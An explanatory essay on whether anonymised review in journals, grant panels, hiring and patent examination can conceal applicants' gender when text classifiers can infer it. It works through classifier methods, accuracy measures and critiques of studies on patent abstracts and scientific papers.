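# Can anonymised review hide an applicant's gender when software can infer it from the text?

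## How anonymised review works and how a program guesses gender from text

In anonymised review, an organisation hides names and other direct identifiers from the people who judge applications, manuscripts or proposals. Many people call it blind review, or double-blind review when the applicants do not know who the reviewers are either. Journals, research funders and employers use it to stop reviewers from favouring or penalising someone because of gender, and often also to keep fame, nationality or a well-known university from influencing the judgement. Its value against gender bias is now in dispute, because computer programs can guess an author's gender from the text alone better than chance.

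### What the reviewer does not see

In journals, authors do most of the anonymising themselves. In *Double-anonymous peer review*, the publisher Springer Nature tells them to remove names, affiliations and email addresses from the manuscript, its figures and the file's metadata, and to leave out acknowledgements and funding information. They cite their own earlier papers in the third person. The argument, data and prose stay in the manuscript, and anything the authors have already put online stays there. The publisher warns that a preprint (a version posted before review) makes authors easier to find, and that it can only trust reviewers not to look.

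Applicants for NASA research grants also redact their own proposals, deleting or replacing identifying words before review. NASA's *Guidelines for Proposers to ROSES Dual-Anonymous Peer Review Programs* forbid the names of people and institutions outside the reference list, as well as logos and any pronoun that shows a team member's sex. Applicants must even remove the city from which someone would fly to a conference, since it could identify a university. The proposal keeps the scientific plan and a budget without salaries. The team's names and credentials go in a separate document, which the panel receives only after rating every proposal, and only for proposals with a realistic chance of selection. NASA concedes that some work is so specialised that reviewers may recognise the team anyway.

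In 2015, the UK Civil Service made name-blind recruitment its default for most externally advertised posts. Manzoni (2015), in *Name-blind recruitment*, said that the people sifting applications would no longer see a candidate's name, title, age, address, email, telephone number, nationality or immigration details. One reader replied that hiding his age would achieve little, because his employment history went back to 1974. In July 2025, the minister Georgia Gould described name-blind recruitment as already in wide use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). The Home Office's *Your application* page asks candidates to omit their name, their age and links to online profiles, but it also asks for at least three years of employment history, including any gaps. If women take more parental leave than men, a gap is a proxy for gender, meaning that it is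 statistically linked to the applicant's gender without stating it.

Anonymised patent examination is still only a proposal in the United States. Inventors' first names are readily available to examiners, as the National Law Review notes. Legal scholars have suggested hiding the names during examination, but examiners would still see the unaltered description of the invention. In *Gendered Words and Patent Grant Rates*, Gerhardt, Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues (2026) trained programs on patent abstracts to find out whether hiding names would be enough. The patent office has applied a version of the proposal to its own AI search tool. According to the National Law Review, it left applicant, inventor and assignee information out of the tool's training data for fear of biasing it.

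The reasoning in all four settings is that reviewers cannot act on what they do not know. Tvrznikova (2018) argues in *Case for the double-blind peer review* that, because implicit biases influence decisions, reviewers should have less exposure to information that has no bearing on quality. Telling people to be fair is a weaker remedy. NASA already gave its reviewers explicit criteria, but it explains in *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* that these did not disrupt bias consistently enough.

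But the argument assumes that reviewers can learn an applicant's gender only from the name and the other deleted details. If the remaining text also reveals it, reviewers may still know the applicant's gender.

Some defences of anonymised review do not need that premise. NASA describes complete anonymity as an unrealistic goal, but says that a panel has no occasion to discuss the team if the proposal never mentions it. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (Yim, Nadan and colleagues, 2022) cites several authors who hold that hiding names reduces the perception of bias whether or not it reduces bias, and adds that the perception alone can discourage people from staying in a field.

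### Building a gender classifier

A gender classifier is a program that learns from texts labelled by their authors' gender and then guesses the gender of a new text's author. Researchers rarely have a statement of gender from each author, so they commonly infer it from first names. Gerhardt and colleagues, for instance, used a commercial name service and kept only the inventors whom it classified with at least 70% certainty. These inferred labels have only two values, and some are wrong.

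The program then needs numbers in place of words. A common method is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer texts in the collection contain it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, a study of German résumés, use this version:

TF-IDF = tf × (ln(N / df) + 1)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, df is the number of texts that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a collection of three sentences:

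1. The hair clip holds hair.
2. The clip holds the cable.
3. The bracket holds the pipe.

Researchers usually discard words like "the" first. "Holds" occurs in all three sentences, so its weight is ln(3/3) + 1, which is 1. "Clip" occurs in two, so its weight is ln(3/2) + 1, or about 1.41. "Hair" occurs in only one, so its weight is ln(3/1) + 1, or about 2.10, and because it occurs twice in that sentence, its value there is 4.20. With the vocabulary in alphabetical order (bracket, cable, clip, hair, holds, pipe), the first sentence becomes the row 0, 0, 1.41, 4.20, 1, 0. The row doesn't record word order, so "Hair holds hair clip" would produce the same one.

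Logistic regression turns such a row into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight for that word, then adds the products and a constant to get a total, z. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that training on a much larger collection had produced weights of 0.5 for "hair", −0.4 for "bracket" and zero for all other words, and a constant of −0.6. The hair clip sentence then has a z of 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that its author is a woman. For the bracket sentence, the probability is 0.19. The cable sentence contains neither "hair" nor "bracket", so its z equals the constant and the probability is 0.35.

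During training, the program starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce a total penalty over all the labelled texts. The penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong guess adds far more to the total than a hesitant one. Leininger and colleagues add a further penalty for each nonzero weight, in proportion to its size. Most weights then become zero, which leaves a short list of words that a person can read.

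A program with thousands of adjustable weights can score well on its training texts by picking up chance patterns in them, so researchers set some texts aside, often a fifth, and measure its accuracy only on those. Leininger and colleagues had 1,200 résumés from each language model they examined, but these came from only 30 candidate profiles, so they kept all the résumés from one profile on the same side of the split. Otherwise the program might have learned a profile's quirks in training and used them to guess in the test. They also repeated the split 30 times, because with so few profiles a single split could produce a high score by chance.

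A transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT and today's large language models, represents each word in the context of the others. It starts with a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Each layer then recalculates that list by mixing in information from the rest of the passage, giving more weight to the most relevant words. "Strap" therefore gets different numbers in a sentence about a bra than in one about a lorry. A final layer converts the result into a probability, much as logistic regression does. The model has usually processed a lot of general text before training on the labelled examples.

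A TF-IDF classifier is easier to interpret than a richer model because it produces a list of weighted words. Leininger and colleagues chose the method for that reason, though they accepted that a richer model might detect signals that theirs missed.

### Topic and style

A correct guess can come from a text's topic or its style. Topic includes the hair clip, or a résumé line about captaining the women's rowing team. Style includes sentence length, hedging and the choice between synonyms. An editor or a program could rewrite the prose in a uniform style, but often couldn't remove the topic, because it is what the reviewer is assessing. For example, an examiner can't assess a patent application for a bra without knowing what the product is.

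TF-IDF does not separate topic from style. It treats a topic word like "hair" and a style word like "approximately" the same way, as columns in a table. The usual cleaning steps make the method depend more on topic, because they remove words like "the" and "it" and reduce every verb to its dictionary form, which discards grammar that carries much of a writer's style. A high score from a word-based classifier is therefore weak evidence that women and men write in different styles, since they may be writing about different topics.

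A better test holds the content fixed. Leininger and colleagues had language models write résumés from identical profiles under men's and women's names, so differences between the résumés could not come from the candidates' qualifications. But the wording is the language models', and real applicants may write quite differently.

### Four measures of success

Most studies first report accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right. Accuracy can be very misleading when one group is much larger than the other. The following invented results are for a test set of 900 men and 100 women.

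| Method | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "man" | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Classifier, ordinary cut-off | 70 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 70% | 70% | 0.77 |
| Same classifier, strict cut-off | 20 of 100 | 873 of 900 | 89.3% | 58.5% | 0.77 |

The top row gives the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. It is 90%, higher than the accuracy of either version of the classifier, even though it ignores the text. Balanced accuracy corrects for the unequal group sizes by averaging the share of women and the share of men whom the method classifies correctly. Chance is 50% on this measure.

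Both kinds of accuracy depend on the cut-off, which is the probability score above which the program labels a text "woman". The two lower rows come from the same program with the same scores, but the last row uses a very high cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a chosen cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen woman's text has a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man's, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

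Many researchers avoid the problem by testing on equal numbers of women and men, discarding men's texts at random if necessary. The majority baseline is then 50%, and accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. Readers need to know which kind of test set an accuracy figure came from, because 70% is a moderate success on equal groups but twenty percentage points below the baseline on the 900 men and 100 women above.

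### From a correct guess to a changed decision

Suppose a classifier does well on a fair test. Four things have to hold before its success shows that anonymity fails:

1. The text carries a gender signal, that is, something in it makes one gender more likely than it was before anyone read the text.
2. The actual reviewer detects that signal.
3. The reviewer acts on it and marks the applicant up or down.
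4. The altered mark changes an outcome, such as who gets the grant or the interview.

A classifier's test score is evidence only about the text, not about anything further down the list. The program has learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, with every mistake corrected. A human reviewer has had no such training, seldom finds out whether a private guess was right, and is busy judging something else. Gerhardt and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers may not mirror human evaluators and leave the question to future research, though they find it plausible that an examiner would guess "woman" on reading an application that mentions a bra. Reviewers may also have information that these classifiers do not use, such as remembering the same project from a conference talk. Evidence about people also does not establish what an AI screener (a language model that scores or chooses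 between applicants) can detect.

Detecting an applicant's gender does not necessarily lead to bias. A reviewer may suspect that the applicant is a woman and still give the same mark. Even a slightly lower mark does not change the outcome for a candidate far above or below the cutoff. Leininger and colleagues are right to call recoverable gender information a prerequisite for bias and not to treat it as evidence of discrimination.

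A gender gap can also survive anonymity without anyone guessing an applicant's gender. Reviewers may prefer certain wording, and women and men may differ in how often they use it. If a panel rewards sweeping claims and the men in the applicant pool make more of them, the men will come out ahead even if no reviewer knows who wrote what. Gerhardt and colleagues report a pattern that would fit this explanation. Abstracts with shorter words and a more varied vocabulary failed more often, and women's abstracts had, on average, slightly shorter words and a slightly more varied vocabulary. But this correlation may have nothing to do with examiners' taste in prose, since some fields have both more women and lower grant rates.

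The two routes call for different remedies. Better redaction can make gender harder to guess, but it does nothing about a preference for wording. Changing that preference would take different scoring criteria, though no change may be needed where the wording reflects the quality of the work. The two routes would also affect scores differently. If reviewers act on guesses, a man they mistake for a woman will get the mark they would have given a woman. If they respond only to wording, the guess will make no difference, and a man who writes the way women more often do will lose as many points as a woman who writes that way.

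## Predicting an inventor's gender from patent abstracts

Patent applications are convenient for testing whether a text reveals its author's gender, because they are public and numerous, and nearly all end in a recorded outcome. Gerhardt and colleagues collected 272,401 applications to the US patent office, filed between 2013 and 2020, each naming a single inventor based in the United States. By June 2022, 62% had become patents, the applicants had abandoned 27%, and 11% were still pending. Women's applications had become patents less often than men's (52% against 64%), and they failed more often in all eight technical fields in the study.

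The researchers studied only single inventors so that they could tie each text to one person's gender. They left out foreign inventors, whose habits might differ for cultural reasons. To avoid counting an invention several times, they kept only its first application, since related filings often reuse the same abstract. The resulting sample is unusual, and the researchers concede that lone inventors may favour certain fields or hire different lawyers.

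The researchers dropped the roughly 4% of inventors whose names were too ambiguous to indicate their gender, which left 234,100 men and 26,718 women, or 8.76 men for every woman. They required only 70% certainty to label an inventor's gender, whereas *Closing the gender gap in patenting*, a patent office working paper by Pairolero, Toole and colleagues (2022), used labels that generally required 97%. Wrong labels blur the difference between the groups, so the programs might have scored somewhat higher with the inventors' true genders.

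### How often the programs were right

Only two of the eight fields, transportation and mechanical engineering, had enough women for the test. Together they made up half the data. Both are broad administrative groupings, and despite their names, between them they include applications for bras, jewellery and baby products. The researchers trained separate programs for each field, so that a program could not score well just by telling a mechanical invention from a vehicle.

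They used DeBERTa, a transformer model from 2020, and logistic regression on TF-IDF values. For each of nine runs, they drew a new random sample of men's applications to match the number of women's, trained each program on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%. They then averaged the results.

| Field | Logistic regression | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 65.9% | 57.3% |
| Mechanical engineering | 68.6% | 58.7% |

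The test used equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Logistic regression was right about two times in three, while DeBERTa did only a little better than guessing. These accuracies do not carry over to the real pool, which has nearly nine men for every woman.

These results probably understate what software can extract. The programs had only the abstract, whereas an examiner has the full description, the drawings and the claims (the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover). The models are also old. A first version of the study, *Gendered Words and Grant Rates* (2024), appeared two years ago, and language models have improved a great deal since.

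### The most telling words

After each of nine runs, Gerhardt and colleagues listed the 20 words that most influenced the logistic regression's predictions. Ten words appeared on all nine lists: "hair", "child", "infant", "decorative", "cosmetic", "garment", "jewelry", "breast", "user" and "pet". "Wearer", "clothing" and "baby" appeared on eight lists, "skin" and "article" on six, and "pillow", "learning", "bra", "covering" and "strap" on five.

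The list shows which words helped the program, but not which gender each word pointed to. To find out, the researchers first used the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of more than a billion words from fiction, magazines, speech and other sources. They counted how often each word followed "her" or "his", either directly or with one word in between, as in "her long hair". They then corrected for "his" being about 1.3 times as common as "her" overall. Of the 16 words that occurred often enough to compare, 13 followed "her" more often than "his" after this correction.

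This test is indirect, because a phrase like "her baby" refers to the mother and is very weak evidence of who designs cots. The researchers' second check is much better because it uses the patent data itself. For each word, they compared how often it appeared in women's applications and in men's, as a ratio, after adjusting for the larger number of men.

| Word | Lean in general English | Frequency in women's applications relative to men's |
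|---|---|---|
| bra | her, 7,748% | 32.09 |
| jewelry | her, 500% | 11.73 |
| baby | her, 358% | 11.23 |
| infant | her, 208% | 9.84 |
| hair | her, 118% | 8.66 |
| breast | her, 320% | 8.50 |
| garment | his, 76% | 7.06 |
| clothing | her, 32% | 5.71 |
| pillow | her, 25% | 5.01 |
| child | her, 208% | 4.89 |
| pet | his, 14% | 4.21 |
| skin | her, 43% | 2.90 |
| strap | her, 87% | 2.90 |
| covering | her, 46% | 2.25 |
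| article | his, 96% | 2.12 |
| learning | her, 2% | 1.50 |

All 16 words are more common in women's applications, including the three that lean towards "his" in general English. For comparison, "the", "be", "to" and "of" had values between 0.99 and 1.06. The researchers also asked ChatGPT for masculine words, and three of its suggestions, "beard", "barbell" and "grill", had values of about 0.5 or 0.6.

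Men filed 8.76 times as many applications as women, so a word can have a large value in the last column even if women did not write most of the applications containing it. The value of 8.66 for "hair", for example, means that the word appears in about as many men's applications as women's. The article also states that women filed almost eleven times as many "hair" applications as men, which cannot be right if its own ratio is correct. Of the words in the table, only "bra", "jewelry", "baby" and "infant" appear in more women's applications than men's.

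These words are also rare. "Hair" occurs in just over 900 of some 256,000 abstracts. If women wrote half of those 900, fewer than 2% of women's abstracts mention hair. Other words on the list will help identify other women, but many applications by women probably contain none of them, so the program has to rely on much weaker clues.

### Style or subject?

Logistic regression did better than DeBERTa. Gerhardt and colleagues reason that logistic regression responds to individual words, while DeBERTa responds more to meaning. They suggest that women's and men's applications may therefore differ more in writing style than in subject, but add that the study does not settle the question.

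The evidence suggests that the software infers gender more from an invention's subject matter than from writing style. Nearly all the words that indicate gender name a product, a part of the body or the person who will use the invention. Someone describing a hair clip can hardly avoid the word "hair". TF-IDF picks up both subject matter and style, but the researchers had already removed much of the style by deleting common words, numbers and punctuation and reducing verbs to their dictionary forms.

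DeBERTa may have scored low only because it did not suit the data. A transformer can use the word "bra" as easily as logistic regression can, but DeBERTa was trained on normal sentences, and the researchers appear to have given it the same stripped text. It also has far more weights to adjust, which makes it harder to train well on a modest number of examples.

A fairer test of style would measure grammar and compare patents in the same field. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022) came closer to this in *Investigating individual writing style as a contributor to gender gaps in science*. They took granted patents with one inventor and one lawyer, matched women's and men's patents by field and year, and counted two groups of features in each abstract. Pronouns, questions and the word "and" marked an "involved" style, which addresses the reader. Past tense, numbers and determiners such as "the"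 marked an "informational" style. Gerhardt and colleagues had deleted most of these features.

The ratio of involved to informational features was only about 2.3% higher for women inventors than for men. Women used more of both kinds of feature, which the ratio doesn't show. The gap may also partly reflect differences in subject, because the fields were broad and the largest, with 37% of the matched patents, was "Others". A difference this small seems unlikely to produce an accuracy of two-thirds.

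### Who wrote the abstract?

A more basic difficulty with reading an inventor's style from a patent is that the inventor usually did not write it. Pairolero and colleagues explain that most inventors hire a patent attorney or agent to prepare the application. Crouch (2021), in *Grant Rate by Size and Representation*, looked at 30,000 published applications that were granted or abandoned during four weeks of early 2021 and found that a registered practitioner had represented the applicant in over 99% of them.

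That figure may be too high for lone inventors. Large organisations filed 74% of the applications that Crouch counted, and only four of their roughly 22,000 applications had no practitioner. In Gerhardt and colleagues' sample, 56% of applicants claimed small-entity status, which brings lower fees and generally means no more than 500 employees. Even if every unrepresented applicant in Crouch's sample was small, they made up less than 4% of the small applicants. The share could be higher among individuals working alone, but the patent-abstract data do not record it. According to a note by the US patent office (USPTO), women are more likely than men to enter the patent system through small organisations, which often lack legal help. Women may therefore write their own applications a little more often than men.

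When a practitioner handles the application, the inventor supplies the invention but the practitioner writes most of the text. If the style carried a strong gender signal, it should therefore mainly reflect the practitioner's gender. Kedrick and colleagues found some sign of this. The ratio of involved to informational features was 5.1% higher when the lawyer was a woman, more than twice the gap between women and men inventors. Men handle the vast majority of patents, so most women's inventions reach the examiner in text written mostly by a man.

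When Kedrick and colleagues repeated the analysis on the claims of 7,616 patents, the gap by inventor's gender remained, but the lawyer's gender no longer made a significant difference. They suggest that the rigid legal format of claims suppresses a lawyer's personal style. If so, it should suppress an inventor's style at least as much, so the remaining gap may come from differences in what women and men invent that the broad field categories do not fully capture.

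Gerhardt and colleagues recognise the problem and propose research on whether women and men attorneys write differently. They also describe how the founder of the underwear company Spanx wanted a female patent attorney, found none in her state, and struggled to explain to a male attorney why anyone needed the product. Her difficulty came from the invention's subject, so rewording the application would not have removed it.

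Language models may weaken whatever gender signal is left in writing style. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) tested how well such models draft patent abstracts and found the results often comparable to human work, though the human abstracts varied more in style and tone. A machine-written abstract would still describe the invention, and a product such as a bra could still hint at the inventor's gender.

### Predicting which applications succeed

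Gerhardt and colleagues also tried to predict which applications would become patents. They used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. Each tree sorts applications using a series of questions, such as whether the average word length exceeds a certain number of letters. The program's inputs were the inventor's gender, the patent class, subject keywords and measures of the text such as sentence length. Its predictions were correct 62% of the time.

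The program's 62% accuracy is not much of an achievement. The researchers compare it with 50%, which is the wrong baseline because they had balanced the sample by gender, not by outcome. Going by their own figures, about 65% of the decided applications in such a sample would have succeeded, so a program that always guessed "granted" would have beaten theirs. If they counted pending applications as failures, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 58% of the time, slightly less often than their program.

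The program also ranked its inputs by how much they contributed to its predictions. The top 14 were all measures of the text. Type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number, came first with a score of 4.17, followed by the unevenness of word lengths (3.80) and syllables per word (3.79). The inventor's gender scored 0.78 and came nineteenth, just below the subject keywords "system", "assembly" and "user". The researchers take this as further evidence that how a patent is written matters.

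The ranking is a poor guide to that. Random forests tend to give higher scores to measurements with many possible values than to yes-or-no facts such as gender, because there are more places to split them. The subject information was also spread over hundreds of columns, including one for each patent class, so no single column could score highly. The scores of the 14 text measures total about 46. If all the scores add up to 100, as they normally do, the other inputs account for more than half the total, and most of those describe the subject.

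The differences in the text measures also don't consistently disadvantage women. Failed applications tended to have harder-to-read abstracts, but women's abstracts were slightly easier to read than men's. Women's higher type-token ratio may just reflect their slightly shorter abstracts, since words repeat more as a text gets longer.

Money could also explain a link between prose and success. Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026) reports that, among applications decided during most of January 2026, 80% of those from large organisations succeeded, compared with 61% from small entities and 40% from micro entities. Crouch explains that the micro category is for individuals with fewer than five earlier applications and an income below three times the US household median, though universities can also qualify. An applicant with a large budget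 can pay for a skilled drafter and for continued argument with the examiner. The abstract would then predict the outcome even if no examiner cared about its wording.

An appendix to the study breaks the grant predictions down by field and gender, but its figures are too unreliable to support much until they are corrected. The accuracies by field are 68.3% and 64.8%, much closer to the gender classifier's results than to 62%. The supposed grants also make up exactly half of each field's cases, as one would expect if the two groups were really women and men. If these are gender results, the program recognised the two genders about equally well, which would weaken the researchers' suggestion that women are easier to identify. The breakdown by gender is even less reliable, because it implies that 75% of women's applications succeeded and only 42% of men's, the reverse of what the main text reports.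 The correct predictions for women also add up to 56.8%, although the stated accuracy is 64.8%.

### Subjects with many women and many rejections

If subject is the main gender signal, it matters whether the subjects women work on do badly. Gerhardt and colleagues used a program to convert each sentence of the abstracts into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then group sentences whose numbers were close together. This produced 1,716 clusters, and about 64.5% of the abstracts ended up in at least one.

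Women filed most of the applications in 27 clusters and men in 1,682, while the other seven were evenly split. The researchers labelled any cluster with a rejection rate above the 35% average a "reject cluster". Of the clusters with a majority of women, 23 (85%) were reject clusters, compared with 762 (45%) of those with a majority of men. Common keywords in the women's clusters included "hair", "child", "clothing" and "breast", while those in the men's clusters were all generic terms such as "system", "member" and "plurality".

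The gap could arise even if examiners were no harder on these subjects, because women's applications fail more often overall. Among decided applications, the study's figures imply failure rates of about 42% for women and 29% for men. At those rates, a cluster with equal numbers of women and men would have an expected failure rate of just over 35%, and a cluster with more women would have a higher one. So if the researchers left out pending applications, as they did when comparing official patent classes, a majority of women would be enough to put a typical cluster above their threshold. By subtraction, all seven evenly split clusters were above it too. Isolating the effect of subject would require comparing clusters after adjusting for the inventors' gender.

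The study also uses "rejected" misleadingly, for applications that the applicant abandoned. An examiner's first refusal often starts a negotiation, in which the applicant can respond with arguments or narrower claims. In *The Lone Inventor*, a study of people who file without a lawyer, Gaudry (2012) found that only 41% responded to a first official letter in a way that kept the application pending, and only 32% did so after a second. Both shares were less than half of those for applicants with a lawyer. In *Gender inventorship equity in patent prosecution*, Schuster and Goodman (2025) found that each stage of examination contributes to women's lower overall success rate. Applications from universities were closer to gender parity, both in grants and in whether applicants continued after a refusal.

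A trial at the patent office suggests that practical help can narrow the gender gap in patenting. In 2014 and 2015, the office randomly assigned 2,528 applications that seemed to have no lawyer either to ordinary examination or to a special unit. Examiners in the unit offered to talk applicants through refusals and suggested claims that they could accept. The help raised both groups' chances of a patent, but raised women's by over 12 percentage points more than men's, according to the published version of the study by Pairolero and colleagues, *Closing the Gender Gap in Patenting* (2025). The unit relied on more contact between examiners and inventors, which is the opposite of anonymity. The result may not hold for the typical applicant, because the trial covered only people without lawyers.

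### The case against relying on anonymous examination

Earlier research linked recognisably female names to lower grant rates, which led scholars to propose hiding inventors' names. Gerhardt and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because if a program can infer an inventor's gender from the abstract, an examiner might too, and any bias the name triggered could continue. They also think women would be more exposed than men, because the words that reveal gender mostly indicate women.

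The findings are a reasonable warning that hiding names may not remove all bias. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not test examiners, so their conclusion that the findings "undermine the potential efficacy" of anonymous examination goes beyond the evidence.

The earlier research gives some reason to expect that hiding names would help. Gerhardt and colleagues themselves report that it found a weaker bias when a woman's name did not reveal her gender. Those applications still included their abstracts, with any clues to gender. If examiners could work out gender from the text as easily as from a first name, an ambiguous name should have made little difference.

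The researchers also raise the possibility that an examiner may be prejudiced against the invention itself, which anonymity would not prevent. An examiner who considers hair accessories trivial may be too quick to refuse a new hair clip, whoever invented it. Such refusals would affect women more because they file a larger share of these applications.

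## Predicting gender from scientific papers, essays and online comments

Most anonymous reviewers read text that is closer to a scientific paper than to a patent abstract. Researchers have trained gender classifiers on scientific papers, and on far more personal writing, for over twenty years. The reported accuracies range from no better than chance to above 90%, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

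### From books to tweets

Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2003) reported an early success with formal prose in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*. They took 566 books and articles from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, with equal numbers by women and men in every genre. The documents averaged 34,320 words. To limit the influence of topic, the program counted only 405 function words, such as "the", "with" and "not", and common sequences of parts of speech, such as a preposition followed by an article and a noun. It identified the author's gender correctly in 77.3% of unseen documents. When the researchers trained and tested it on non-fiction alone, accuracy rose to 82.6%.

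Function words still depend partly on topic, though. In non-fiction, women used "she" 21.5 times per 10,000 words and men 8.7 times, while both used "he" about 48 times. The difference probably reflects whom they were writing about more than how they build sentences. Biographies were also the easiest kind of non-fiction to classify, at 90%. Science was harder, at 78.5%, although there were only 26 science documents.

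Later work moved to online writing, partly through PAN, a series of text-analysis contests that in 2013 began asking teams to guess authors' age and gender. In the 2019 contest, teams received 100 tweets per author, from equal numbers of women and men. *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Rangel and Rosso, 2019) reports that the best English entry identified the gender of 84.3% of authors correctly. That entry used logistic regression on n-grams, which are short sequences of words or characters. Such simple methods took the top places overall, and the highest-ranked neural network came eleventh.

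### Scientific papers

Sarawgi, Gajulapalli and Choi (2011), in *Gender Attribution*, suspected that much of the success of earlier classifiers came from differences in topic. They chose five women and five men, all established researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), who worked on different subjects. They took 20 papers from each researcher and kept the first 450 words of each paper. If a paper had authors of both genders, they labelled it with the gender of the person in the advisory role, who may not have written those words.

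They then compared programs that used whole words, sentence grammar, or runs of up to three characters, which capture word endings and very short words. When the training and test sets both included papers by every author, the best program was right 91.5% of the time. But it had been trained on 16 papers by each person, labelled with their gender, so it could succeed by recognising the ten individuals. When the researchers trained on eight authors and tested on the other two, the best accuracy was 76%. The accuracy of a program that used pairs of words fell further, from 85.5% to 62.5%, probably because it had mostly learned each person's research topics.

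Even the 76% is uncertain, because the 200 papers come from only ten people. The three-character program got most of the papers right for eight of the ten. Guessing each person's gender by a single coin toss would get at least eight right about one time in 18.

Bergsma, Post and Yarowsky (2012), in *Stylometric Analysis of Scientific Articles*, studied a much broader set of authors in the same field. They trained on 2,125 papers from 2001 to 2007 and tested on 409 from 2008 and 2009, using all the text from the abstract through the acknowledgements. They inferred gender from the first author's first name and kept only names that were at least 85% likely to belong to one gender.

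Their program combined words, style and grammar and scored 48.2 on F1, a measure that combines the share of women's papers the program found with the share of its "woman" labels that were correct. Labelling every paper as a woman's would score 33.1, which implies that women were first authors of 81 of the 409 test papers, about a fifth.

Bergsma and colleagues do not report an accuracy for gender, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the program mislabelled as many women as men. It would then have identified about 39 of the 81 women and mislabelled about 42 of the 328 men, giving an accuracy of 79.5%, slightly below the 80.2% from always guessing "man". Its balanced accuracy would be about 68%, close to the better patent classifier's result on equal-sized groups.

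Bergsma and colleagues did not control for topic. The words "verb" and "resource" predicted a female author and "parsing" a male one, because women in the field worked more on some problems and men on others. Style and grammar alone still scored 43.3, so topic words do not explain the whole result. But the researchers warn that topics have their own style and that the two are hard to separate fully. They also split the papers into training and test sets by year rather than by author, so some people probably appear in both.

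The same approach was much better at recognising native English speakers. It was right 94.6% of the time, against a majority baseline of 66.9%, so any gender signal in these papers is faint by comparison.

*Gender and Language Use in Changing Demographics* (2018), an anonymous draft, reports a much higher accuracy of 90%, but this figure needs caution. The program used grammar alone to classify computational linguistics papers whose authors were all women or all men. Men had written 1,739 of these papers and women 362, so always guessing "man" would be right 83% of the time. The researchers balanced the groups by oversampling the women's papers, which normally means repeating them. If they did this before dividing the papers into training and test sets, copies of the same paper ended up in both. The program identified all of the women's papers, as one would expect from such a leak.

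Small differences in style between men and women remain when researchers compare papers from the same field and year. In 12,164 single-author abstracts, *Investigating individual writing style as a contributor to gender gaps in science* found that women used slightly more features of the involved style and slightly fewer of the informational style. But gender, field and year together explained only about 7% of the variation in the ratio between the two, so these average differences may be of little help in inferring the gender of a particular abstract's author.

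### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar writing

When Koppel and colleagues trained their program on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or the other way round, its accuracy dropped to barely above 50%. Differences in word counts may explain this. In fiction, women used 809 pronouns per 10,000 words and men 732, so a program that relied on pronouns might put its dividing line at about 770. In non-fiction, women still used more pronouns than men, 331 compared with 291, but both figures are far below 770, so the program would classify both groups as men.

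Other cues disappear in non-fiction. Men used "the" much more than women in fiction (520 times per 10,000 words against 418), but at almost the same rate in non-fiction (611 and 614).

Sarawgi and colleagues had the same problem when they trained programs on blogs and tested them on scientific papers. The three-character program classified 99% of the men's papers correctly but only 18% of the women's, presumably because formal prose by either gender looked more like the men's blogs. A program that counted single words had the best overall accuracy, at 61.5%, and most of the other trained programs scored between 47% and 53%.

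Changing the topic can have a similar effect within one genre. The same researchers trained programs on blogs about six topics and tested them on blogs about a seventh. The two-character program was 80% accurate on history but only 52.5% accurate on politics, where it labelled nearly every author a man.

Some cues reverse from one kind of text to another. In the patent data, women's abstracts were slightly shorter and easier to read than men's. In AI research, *Voices of Her* (2023) found that abstracts with a woman as first author had more words and were harder to read, by a standard readability formula, than those with a man as first author. A classifier that learned these cues from one kind of text would be misled by them in the other.

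But accuracy does not always fall when programs classify a kind of writing they were not trained on. In the 2016 PAN contest, teams trained their programs on tweets, then used them to classify other kinds of writing. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) reports a best score of 75.6% on English blogs, slightly higher than the best score on tweets two years earlier (73.4%). However, there were only 78 blogs, and more than half the teams scored about 60% or less.

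On English posts from other social media, the best score was just 55.8%. The change of genre may not be the reason, since the best score on the same posts was 54.2% in 2014, before the contest required teams to train on a different genre. Some texts seem hard to classify whatever the program was trained on.

### Language models without special training

A general language model can guess an author's gender when simply asked, without labelled examples. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* how harmless-looking prompts lead such models to infer age, location, gender and other traits from people's posts. They add that rewriting the text is a weak defence for traits with few possible values, such as gender.

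Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested whether models could judge from podcast transcripts if two speakers were of the same sex. They gave each model about 200 words from one speaker and a set of utterances from another, and asked how likely a match was. Software had labelled the speakers' sex from their voices, and its labels agreed with the majority judgement of human listeners in 98% of a sample. The researchers set each model's cut-off so that it had the same error rate on matching and non-matching pairs. With speakers from different episodes, GPT-5-mini was wrong 37.7% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 42%, where chance is 50%. Older methods that compare texts by numerical similarity did little better than chance.

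Judging whether two speakers are the same sex is harder than judging the sex of one, so an error rate of 37.7% is better than it sounds. A model that predicted each speaker's sex separately and then compared the two predictions would need to classify about 75% of individuals correctly to classify 62% of pairs correctly. It would get a pair right when both predictions were correct or both were wrong (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625).

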